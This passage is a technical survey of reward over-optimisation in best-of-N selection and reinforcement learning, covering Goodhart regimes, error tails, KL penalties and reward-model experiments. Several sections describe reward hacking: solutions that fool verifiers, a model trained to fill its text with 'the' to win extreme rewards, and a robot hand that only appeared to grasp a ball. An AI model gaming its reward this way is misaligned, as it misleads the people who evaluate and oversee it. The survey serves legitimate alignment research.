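The proof also requires m to have at most one turning point. Gui and colleagues reach this result by working with the changes in m, whereas Khalaf and colleagues worked with its level. In the earlier formula for the gain from one more draw, each rise or fall of m at rank q has the weight $q^N(1-q)$. The rises and falls are the same for every N, so Karlin's theorem now applies, and $V_N$ cannot have more turning points than m.

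Suppose the curve m has one peak, so that it rises up to rank $q_*$ and falls after it. Dividing the gain from one more draw by $q_*^N$ does not change its sign, and it gives each change in m at rank q the weight $(q/q_*)^N(1-q)$. As N grows, this weight shrinks for the rises, where q is below $q_*$, and grows for the falls, where q is above $q_*$. So once the falls outweigh the rises, they do so for every larger N.

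Khalaf and colleagues also intend their theorem for other selection methods. For those, the condition on the odds between two ranks is too weak, even if m has a single peak. *On Preserving or Reversing Higher-Order Unimodality and Convexity by Sign-Regular Kernels* (2025) shows that preserving a single peak requires a similar condition on three ranks at a time. Best-of-N satisfies the condition for any number of ranks at a time.

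With the extra condition, the list of four regimes is complete and covers the example that Khalaf and colleagues use to introduce the problem. In that example, true reward is proportional to $q^{12}(1-q)$ and has one peak. Their formula gives an expected reward of 0.19 at N = 1 and a maximum of 0.68 at N = 12 and 13.

However, their rule for telling the regimes apart fails even for curves with one peak. It classifies curves by the slope of m at the lowest and highest ranks, and it requires a positive slope at the lowest rank for a rise followed by a fall. Their own example, $q^{12}(1-q)$, has zero slope at rank 0, so the rule classifies it as immediate decline, as it does $q^4-q^{25}$. The cubic curve has positive slopes at both ends, so the rule classifies it as steady improvement. The slope at the top rank, if it is not zero, does give the direction of $V_N$ at very large N, but the slope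 at the bottom describes candidates that hardly ever win.

The mistake also affects the method Khalaf and colleagues offer for finding the best N, which searches for the one point where the slope of $V_N$ is zero. The cubic curve has two such points, and the search could return the one near N = 10, which is the trough.

Published curves usually average over many prompts, and averaging can create extra turning points. Gui and colleagues give the example of easy prompts, whose utility peaks at small N, mixed with hard prompts, whose utility peaks at large N. Suppose half of the prompts have $m(q)=8q^2\log(1/q)$, so that their expected utility peaks at 1 when N = 2, and the other half have $m(q)=4000q^{1000}\log(1/q)$, so that theirs peaks at 1 when N = 1,000. The average is 0.50 at N = 2, 0.16 at N = 45 and 0.50 again at N = 1,000, even though each prompt's curve has only one peak. Someone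 who sees a curve recover at large N should therefore check groups of prompts separately before concluding that the proxy is accurate among the highest-scoring candidates.

### Why accuracy and correlation do not settle the regime

The correlation between proxy rank and true utility fixes the value of exactly one extra candidate, the second. For N = 2 the winner's rank has density 2q, and the average rank of a single draw is ½. It follows that

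$$V_2-V_1=2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,\ \text{true utility})$$

A positive correlation means that two candidates are better than one on average. The effect of adding a third or a hundredth candidate depends on the shape of m, which the correlation does not determine. With $m(q)=q^4-q^{25}$ and no variation in utility within a rank, the correlation is 0.87, but the winner of a thousand draws has on average an eighth of the utility of a random candidate.

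For answers that are simply right or wrong, let c be the share of correct answers and A the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. The gain from the second candidate is then

$$c(1-c)(2A-1)$$

This is positive when A exceeds one half, the condition that Yano and colleagues give for the first step. Adding candidates can keep improving the result even when A is barely above one half. For example, if the chance of being correct rises evenly from 40% at the lowest rank to 60% at the highest, A is only 57% and the correlation is 0.12, but each added candidate still raises the chance that the selected one is correct, up to a limit of 60%.

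Two proxies can even share the same accuracy and correlation and end up in different regimes. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and that scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Let one group's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the other's 1.5. A correct answer outscores a wrong one in 71% of pairs whichever group has the larger spread, because only the combined spread matters for a pair. The share of winners that are correct is as follows:

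| | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of wrong answers vary more | 50% | 61% | 65% | 45% | 21% |
| Scores of correct answers vary more | 50% | 61% | 77% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

Neither ranking accuracy nor a best-of-2 trial can distinguish these proxies. In the first row, wrong answers produce more of the extreme scores, and by N = 100 best-of-N is worse than picking at random. Yano and colleagues give a rough formula for the N at which the highest-scoring wrong answer scores as high as the highest-scoring correct one. The formula is $e^{d^2/(2s^2)}$, where d is the difference between the two means and s is the difference between the two standard deviations, and here it gives about 7. They note that this is not the exact peak, which here is N = 5.

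Gui and colleagues found the same problem in simulations where the size of the scoring error depended on true utility. True utility fell in one case even though pairwise accuracy was as high as 83%. In their mathematics experiment, Tulu-3 8B ranked pairs correctly 58% of the time when it saw only the answers and 61% when it saw each question with its words shuffled. Only the first setup produced a statistically clear drop.

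To find out whether more candidates will help or hurt, a developer has to estimate m near the top of the ranking, which requires true labels for high-scoring candidates. The scores alone are not enough. Gui and colleagues tried to predict from the spread of the top scores where limiting N would help, but their predictions were worse than chance, because a reward model may give a few answers exceptionally high scores whether those answers are right or wrong.

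## Scoring errors with thin and thick tails

The curve m, mean true utility at each proxy rank, determines the effect of a larger N, but its shape near the top is hard to observe. One way to predict that shape is to make an assumption about how scoring errors arise. In the *additive-error model*, a candidate's score is its true utility V plus an error X that is independent of V, so a good candidate and a bad one are equally likely to be overrated by any given amount. The effect of a large N then depends mainly on the error's *upper tail*, where the probability of very large errors falls off quickly if the tail is thin and slowly if it is thick.

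### Normal errors

Suppose that V and X are both normal, and let ρ be the correlation between score and true utility. A score one standard deviation higher then predicts a true utility ρ standard deviations higher. The winner's score is the highest of N normal draws, so the winner's expected true utility is ρ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. In standard deviations of true utility:

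| | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum of N standard normal draws | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| ρ = 0.9: winner's true utility | 1.38 | 2.26 | 2.92 |
| ρ = 0.9: winner's score | 1.71 | 2.79 | 3.60 |
| ρ = 0.5: winner's true utility | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| ρ = 0.5: winner's score | 3.08 | 5.02 | 6.48 |

The winner's true utility keeps rising as candidates are added, but more and more slowly. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97ρ, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73ρ. The score also overstates the winner's utility by a growing amount, an effect known as the winner's curse. At ρ = 0.5, the gap grows from 2.3 with 10 candidates to 4.9 with 1,000.

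El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in this case the correlation between score and utility among only the top scorers approaches zero extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the effect "benign" because utility still rises without limit.

### Three errors with the same correlation

Suppose now that half of the candidates are correct, with a true utility of 1, and half are wrong, with a true utility of 0. To score above a cut-off t, a correct candidate needs an error above t − 1 and a wrong one needs an error above t. The share of correct candidates among those that pass is therefore

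$$\frac{P(X>t-1)}{P(X>t-1)+P(X>t)}$$

The table compares three kinds of error, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correlation between score and utility is 0.71 in every row. (These figures, like the other worked examples in this section that name no source, are fresh arithmetic.)

| Share correct above a cut-off of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal error | 95.7% | 99.9% | 99.997% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
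| Laplace error (exponential tails) | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom | 96.1% | 86.8% | 76.4% | 66.0% | 57.8% |

The rows differ because the error distributions differ in how much less likely an error is to exceed t than t − 1. With normal errors, exceeding 3 is only 0.003% as likely as exceeding 2, so a wrong candidate hardly ever makes up the point it lacks. With Laplace errors, each extra unit reduces the probability to 6% of what it was, regardless of the starting point, and selection stops helping. The Student's t error has a power-law tail, so doubling a large error makes it about eight times rarer. Exceeding 10 is 73% as likely as exceeding 9, so lacking a point puts a wrong candidate at little disadvantage. About three candidates in 100,000 score above 10, and they are little better than a random draw.

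The middle row is an instance of the weak form of Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the same plateau occurs when true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential. If error and utility have the same standard deviation, average utility levels off at 0.74.

These results about cut-offs also apply to best-of-N. If the runner-up scores s, the winner is distributed like a random candidate scoring above s. So $V_N$ is the mean utility of candidates scoring above the runner-up, averaged over the runner-up's possible scores. As N grows, the runner-up's score rises above any fixed cut-off.

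### The theorem for thick tails

Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, worked out when selection on V + X stops producing any V at all. The version in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), *Catastrophic Goodhart*, has these conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, which means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed a very high level as one error is. A huge sum then nearly always comes from one huge error, and either of the two can supply it. Power laws and the lognormal distribution qualify.
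- V has a sufficiently thinner tail than X. For some power p > 1, the ratio $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero as t grows.

The mean of V among candidates that score at least t then returns to the mean of V among all candidates. Kwa and Thomas call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The name echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning and does not mean the winner is harmful.

The proof weights each level of utility v by the probability that the error supplies the remaining t − v. It divides the levels into four regions, using a bound h that grows slowly with t:

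- Below −h there are few candidates, and they need even larger errors than the rest.
- Between −h and h lie nearly all candidates. An error above t − v is almost exactly as likely as an error above t, so selection leaves their proportions unchanged.
- Between h and t − h, utility and error both have to be large, which is much rarer than a single huge error.
- Above t − h, utility supplies nearly the whole score. Such candidates are rare because V has the thinner tail.

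The power p must exceed 1 because a candidate in the last region has utility of about t, so even a small share of them could raise the average. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t falls as $t^{-3}$ and the chance of a utility above t falls as $t^{-3.5}$. The share of top scorers with huge utility is then proportional to $t^{-0.5}$, but each has utility of about t, so average utility grows like $\sqrt t$ even though nearly all the winners have high scores because of large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that score and utility become negatively correlated among the top scorers whenever the error has the thicker power-law tail. But the constant in their formula changes sign when the two exponents differ by less than 1, so the correlation is positive in that case. With that correction, their result agrees with the condition p > 1.

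If errors have thin tails, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the mean utility of the top scorers instead grows without limit. Thin here means that, as t grows, the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t. Normal and bounded errors meet this condition, so the result extends the one Gao and colleagues obtained for those two cases.

Under independence, selection can lose its whole gain but can't do worse on average than a random draw. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical sequel to the first post, gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, a candidate passes the cut-off only if V is at least t − x, and removing the lowest values of V can't lower its mean. This holds for every x, so it holds on average, and by the runner-up argument it also holds for best-of-N at every N. Independent error, however thick its tail,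 therefore can't reproduce the two-kind model, in which worthless exploits reduced the winner's utility to zero.

### How soon the gain disappears

The theorem describes a limit, not the N at which utility peaks. In simulations, Kwa and colleagues drew independent errors with half the standard deviation of true utility and tried N up to 65,536. With normal errors, the winner's utility rose throughout. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it peaked at N between about 100 and 1,000 in five of six combinations, and near the largest N in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so thick that its variance is infinite, selection never produced a clear gain.

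Gui and colleagues ran similar tests up to N = 512, with a bounded true utility. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, utility peaked and then fell at all six correlations they tried. A higher correlation moved the peak and made the fall smaller. With 30 degrees of freedom, utility was still rising at N = 512. That distribution also has a power-law tail, so the theorem predicts that utility will eventually return to the average, but only at values of N too large to be practical.

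El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for power-law errors is to select at least the top $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of candidates, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That is the top 14% at a correlation of 0.99 and about half at 0.9. They derive the rule for small errors and a bounded goal, and it is too strict elsewhere. It would rule out any selection for the Student's t error in the table above, although taking the top 26% raises the share of correct candidates from 50% to 96%. In their example with a very accurate measure and a power-law tail for utility too, selection became harmful only around the top one in four million.

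### KL penalties under thick-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which developers hope will limit the damage from errors in the reward, can fail to do so if the reward has a thick tail. Their construction takes the original model and raises the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t. These outputs score at least t, so average reward rises by about c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. For a thick tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

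For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is $t^{-3}$, and take c = 100 and t = 1,000,000. The altered model produces an extreme output once in 10,000 draws. Its average reward is at least about 100 higher, while its divergence from the original is only about 0.003 nats. With an exponential tail, the same gain would require a divergence of nearly 100 nats.

They also prove that if true utility has a thin tail, average utility hardly changes when the divergence is tiny. A model can therefore earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty and be no more useful than before. These results don't require the error to be independent of true utility. But if the error is thin-tailed and independent of an unbounded true utility, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

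The proof shows that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues say that whether training produces them depends on its dynamics. They produced one by training Pythia 1B, a small model, on a reward to which they had added a thick-tailed bonus for the word "the". Late in training, the model wrote text full of "the" and received rewards above a billion.

Best-of-N cannot take this route, because it makes no candidate more than N times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$, the winner's expected reward grows no faster than about $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$. It concludes that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart behaviour. This conclusion holds for the reward, which can't explode at a small divergence. But when θ is below 1, the winner's true utility can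 still return to the average, because the theorem of Kwa and Thomas covers errors with exactly these tails.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem in training, but squeezing finished scores into a fixed range doesn't help best-of-N, which uses only their order. This also limits what we can infer about best-of-N from a score's tail, since taking logarithms of positive scores can turn a thick tail into a thin one without changing which candidate is selected.

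### What measurements of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, except for Starling's rewards for random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with very high rewards. Producing the best one in 1% of answers would have raised average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. They concluded that the rewards are consistent with thin tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are thin-tailed.

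*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports similar evidence from 5,000 rewards for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, with a small Llama model as the generator and Skywork-Reward-V2 as the scorer. The upper tail of each set of rewards closely matched that of a normal distribution.

Such estimates depend on few observations. The Hill estimator, the usual tool for thick tails, infers the tail's rate of decline from the largest values in a sample. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies it separately to each prompt and explains that using only the very largest values makes the estimate noisy, while including more brings in ordinary values that do not follow the tail's pattern. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol for catching false findings of thick tails. Even a sample of 16,000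 texts will probably contain no example of a fault that occurs less than once in 23,000 draws.

Knowing the score's tail exactly would not be enough to determine how error relates to utility. In the two-kind model, scores never rise much above 1, so their tail is as thin as possible, but a large N still makes the winner worthless.

### Whether error can be independent of utility

A critic in the discussion of the 2023 post called the independence assumption implausible. People usually worry about a proxy because it works in the ordinary cases they chose it for and fails in others. A smile normally indicates a happy person, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. An expert's rating normally tracks the quality of a research proposal, but not if the proposal is skillfully manipulative. Neither failure resembles random noise that affects all candidates alike.

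Kwa and Thomas largely accept this. Their post already listed independence among its strong assumptions, and noted that complicated plans probably vary more in their effects and are also harder to evaluate. They defended independence as a reasonable toy assumption, since the features that make a plan good may differ from those that win approval for no good reason, such as an optimistic tone. They also thought it worth showing that selection can fail even when the error is independent of utility. In a later comment under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), one of the authors called independence "pretty unrealistic" and said there was no obvious way to weaken the assumption.

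An unbiased error, which averages zero at every level of utility, can still cause selection to favour bad candidates. Suppose good candidates get accurate scores, while a candidate v standard deviations below average gets an error of either +v² or −v², with equal probability. A candidate four standard deviations below average then scores 12 half of the time. An accurately scored candidate would have to be twelve standard deviations above average to match it, which is far rarer. As the cut-off rises, the selected candidates get worse without limit. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs an error of this kind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct one whose variance, as well as its mean, is the same at every level of utility. Only the thickness of its tail varies. The tail is thickest for the worst candidates, which drives the expected utility of the top scorers to minus infinity.

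The problem can also occur when errors have thin tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility is standard normal, candidates within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with variance 4, and all others are scored exactly. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large errors. The paper gives the limiting utility as 0, but it is 1, because the mediocre candidates with the highest utility need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Utility is still bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if every candidate had an independent normal error with variance 4, so scoring outstanding candidates more accurately makes selection worse in this example.

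Majka and El-Mhamdi study two kinds of dependence between utility and error. If the two are jointly normal, expected utility is a straight-line function of the score, so it rises throughout or, if the error is strongly and negatively tied to utility, falls throughout. In their other case, candidates with low utility tend to have larger errors, and the utility of the top scorers falls to its minimum. They report that it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. The reversal arises because they measure selection by the score. Their errors with different tails are all rescalings of one variable, so candidates rank the same by error in each case. Whatever the tail, the top 1% by error have an average utility of 0.01, compared with 1 for all candidates. In this example, the thickness of the tail therefore makes almost no difference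 to best-of-N at large N, where error dominates the score.

Kwa and colleagues found thin tails in open reward models, so they think gold reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because error and utility were dependent. They allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had thicker tails. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, best-of-N did worse than random selection when the size of the error varied with utility, which cannot happen when the error is independent of utility. If the largest errors do occur in particular kinds of candidate, the winner's value at large N depends mostly on how good those candidates are.

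## Reward models checked against a stronger reward model

Measuring how good the top-scoring candidates are requires a standard other than the score that selected them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used human judges. They trained a reward model on paid labellers' comparisons of 64,832 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then optimised a language model against it, mostly by reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate examples. Their appendix also contains the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N that later papers adopted.

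Solutions to school mathematics problems are easier to check, because a final answer is either right or wrong. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model, the generator, write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. They marked each solution by its final answer and trained a second model, the *verifier*, to predict the mark. On new problems they returned the solution with the highest verifier score. With models of 6 billion parameters, the share of problems solved rose until the verifier was ranking 400 solutions per problem, and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that beyond this point the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" outweighs the benefit of searching. Nobody designed these solutions to fool the verifier, so they are exploits in the sense used here. A large generator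 with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues infer that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse heuristics, which may help explain why exploits existed. In most of their tests they ranked only 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

### A gold model in place of human judges

Open-ended responses have no final answer to check, and collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve is too expensive. Telling a 60% preference rate from a 58% one with reasonable confidence takes nearly 5,000 comparisons at each of the two values of N. Gao and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2023) therefore replaced the human judges with a *gold* reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and defined its score as the truth.

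The gold model first labelled the proxies' training data. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the better one. Gao and colleagues kept 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They left out two even smaller proxies that were hardly better than chance. The gold model then scored the answers that each proxy selected.

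A cheap judge also makes it possible to measure every N from one pool of candidates. If the pool holds M candidates, the one ranked k-th from the bottom by the proxy wins in a random subset of N with probability

$$\binom{k-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the winner's average gold score for any N up to M, with much less noise than drawing random subsets. This method requires a gold score for nearly every candidate in the pool, which human labellers could not have supplied for pools of this size.

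### The fitted curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N they computed the divergence from N alone with the formula given earlier, log N − (N−1)/N, which makes d 1.18 for ten candidates, 1.90 for a hundred and 2.43 for a thousand. They shifted the scores so that a single draw has an average gold reward of 0, and scaled gold reward to have a variance of 1. The gold reward of the winner then followed

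$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy. They chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and then tested it on a new run with N up to 60,000, which it predicted well. That is better evidence than a good fit to data already in hand.

The α term is close to what independent, normally distributed errors would produce. Under such errors, the winner's utility is proportional to the expected maximum of N normal draws, which is between 1.30 and 1.33 times d for N between 10 and 1,000. If those were the only errors, gold reward would rise almost linearly with d. The β term measures the departure from that line. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, in which selection picks answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy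 keeps giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks where this is zero:

$$d_*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d_*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta},\qquad N_*\approx e^{1+\alpha^2/(4\beta^2)}$$

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The paper plots the fitted coefficients without listing them, so take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration. Gold reward then peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. The average winner there scores 1.25 standard deviations above a single draw. In general the peak N depends only on the ratio of the coefficients, and it is extremely sensitive to that ratio. (The figures in the table, and the other conversions to N below, are fresh arithmetic from the fitted form.)

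| α/β | Peak d | Peak N | N at which the winner is no better than a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 25 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 147 | 24 million |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 200 billion |
| 6 | 3.0 | 22,000 | about 10¹⁶ |

With α/β = 5, though, a developer could misjudge the best N by a factor of ten and lose little of the gain. Ten candidates give 72% of the maximum gain, a hundred give 94%, and 60,000 still give 93%.

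This is a much gentler fall than in the model with one kind of worthless exploit. With an exploit rate of 1%, utility in that model peaked at about ten candidates and was worse than a random draw from N = 69. A fitted curve that also peaks at ten candidates falls to the level of a random draw only at about N = 740. The loss in the exploit model at first grows in proportion to N, whereas in the fitted curve each tenfold increase in N adds only about 2.3β to the loss.

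One explanation is that the proxies had no single disastrous fault but overrated high-scoring answers more and more. Another is that each prompt had its own exploit, with rates that varied enormously between prompts. If exploit rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in ten to one in a million, each tenfold increase in N makes exploits the likely winners on about another fifth of the prompts. The average over prompts then falls steadily even though each prompt's own fall is abrupt, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

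The formula must also fail eventually, because the gold reward it predicts falls without limit, while a winner's actual gold reward cannot be lower than the lowest score the gold model gives to any answer.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, with its own coefficients:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The fitted curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues note that it probably does not hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in score, so at a given divergence it has both gained and lost less gold reward. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores and reaches a higher peak in gold reward. In these experiments,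 penalizing the divergence did not increase the gold reward at any given divergence, and had about the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count. For best-of-N, α also changed smoothly. The peak N grows exponentially with the square of α/β, so a small decrease in β greatly increases the number of candidates that are safe to draw. Halving β while α stays the same doubles the best attainable gold reward and moves a peak at 25 candidates to 22,000.

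Training on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though α and β followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely lowered the loss. Averaged over proxy sizes, it was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

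When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with one of 6 billion, the larger model's answers started out better and gained less from selection. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold reward was also nearly the same. They had expected the larger model to over-optimise sooner. They tested only two generator sizes, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

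### Small proxies and noisy labels

Human labels are less consistent than those from Gao and colleagues' gold model, which always labelled a given pair the same way. In the summary project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%.

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisier labels. They reused answers from an earlier study of reward-model ensembles, which had generated 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts with the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs. Half of the runs used the gold model's labels unchanged, and the other half added 25% random label noise. With four random seeds for each combination, there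 were 32 training runs. Each proxy then scored all 12,600 answers to 800 prompts.

Even without label noise, gold reward rose and then fell as N increased in runs with 10,000 and 20,000 training pairs. This pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and clearer with less training data. In some runs, gold reward declined from the second candidate onwards, so a single draw was best. With noisy labels, some runs at 20,000 and 80,000 pairs declined or stayed flat at small and moderate N, then recovered late. As the earlier mixture of easy and hard prompts showed, an average over prompts can recover late even if no single prompt's curve does.

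The effect of training data is harder to interpret than the effect of noise. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy trained on little data may give a deceptive gain at small N, while one trained on more data may show its errors early, so that gold reward falls at once. If so, the fall after a peak is less visible with more data partly because there is no rise before it. This explanation fits badly with Gao and colleagues' finding that more data made selection better. The two experiments differ in proxy size, gold model, noise and number of passes over the data (five here), so either pattern could come from details of the set-up. Khalaf and colleagues also report which runs fell by describing plotted curves, without a count or a statistical test.

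The 25% noise rate is close to the rate at which people disagreed about summaries, but people mostly disagree about pairs that are nearly equal in quality, while random flips are just as common on pairs where one answer is obviously better. A flipped label on an obvious pair teaches the proxy something badly wrong, so these runs may overstate the harm from human disagreement.

### Whether accuracy predicts the fall

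Developers usually compare reward models by *accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. If errors are normal and independent of true utility, accuracy determines everything about best-of-N. With ρ as the correlation between score and true utility,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

and the winner of N draws gets, as before, a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect scorer would give, so a larger N never does harm. A reward model with 75% accuracy would deliver 71% of the possible gain at every N, and one with 60% accuracy would deliver 31%.

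Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how far real reward models depart from this relation, which they worked out numerically, believing that it had no simple formula. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured accuracy on a standard test set. They also ran best-of-1,280 on 2,733 prompts and compared the gold reward gained by selecting on the proxy with that gained by selecting on the gold model.

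The correlation between accuracy and this share of the possible gain was 0.75, so accuracy accounted for a little over half of the variation. For reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.64. Some best-of-N results lay well off the curve expected under normal errors. Among reward models of similar accuracy, gold reward fell noticeably as N grew for some and hardly at all for others.

Even the correlation of 0.75 probably overstates how useful accuracy is as a guide. The ninety pairs all come from the same ten models, so they are far from independent. Deliberately corrupting the labels also produced a wider range of quality than a developer usually has to choose from. When Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data, the reward models were closer in accuracy and the correlation was much lower.

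The choice of test prompts also mattered. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, compared with only 0.29 for accuracy on ordinary chat prompts. Testing five answers per prompt instead of two slightly raised the rank correlation between accuracy and best-of-1,280 results, from 0.635 to 0.656. A direct trial of best-of-5 reached 0.666, which is hardly an improvement and is consistent with the earlier argument that results at small N are a poor guide to results at large N.

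However, Gao and colleagues found weak support for the idea that proxies with the same validation loss hold up equally well at N = 1,000, whether they reached that loss through their size or their training data. The earlier result of Gui and colleagues, that ranking accuracy was nearly as good a guide as the top scores, points the same way. Together, the studies support using accuracy to reject poor reward models, but not to decide whether to sample 100 or 10,000 candidates with a good one.

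### Faults in the gold model

A gold model is also a proxy, and answers can exploit it too. Gao and colleagues print the answers that one of their proxies selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the winner was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 candidates, the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold reward of −0.34. At 30,000, the proxy selected an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles. Its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, even though the answer is wrong.

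Errors like this can distort the measured curve in either direction. If the gold model and the proxy share a fault, both overrate the same answers, and gold reward keeps rising while real quality falls. This is quite possible when both start from the same family of language models. Gao and colleagues cite correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human judges. They also note that a gold model leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. In an early experiment with human feedback, for example, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

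Gold reward can also fall mainly because of the gold model rather than the proxy. When Wen and colleagues used the reward model trained on clean labels as the gold model, gold reward hardly fell for any proxy. When they used one trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, gold reward fell for nearly all of them, although the accuracies were similar. Some of those proxies were trained on cleaner labels than the gold model was, so part of the fall may reflect the gold model's mistakes about very good answers.

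Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports tests in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question, an open reward model called OASST picked one, and the researchers checked whether it was correct:

| Test | Correct at the best N | Correct at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, the school problems of Cobbe and colleagues | 79.3% | 71.5% |
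| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Two newer reward models of similar size did worse than OASST on the school problems, and their accuracy also fell at large N. In one printed example, the task is to find the difference between two people's laundry. The selected solution works through it in numbered steps but takes half of the wrong person's amount. OASST ranked this incorrect solution at or near the top of 1,000 answers. On another question, it ranked a short, correct solution 976th.

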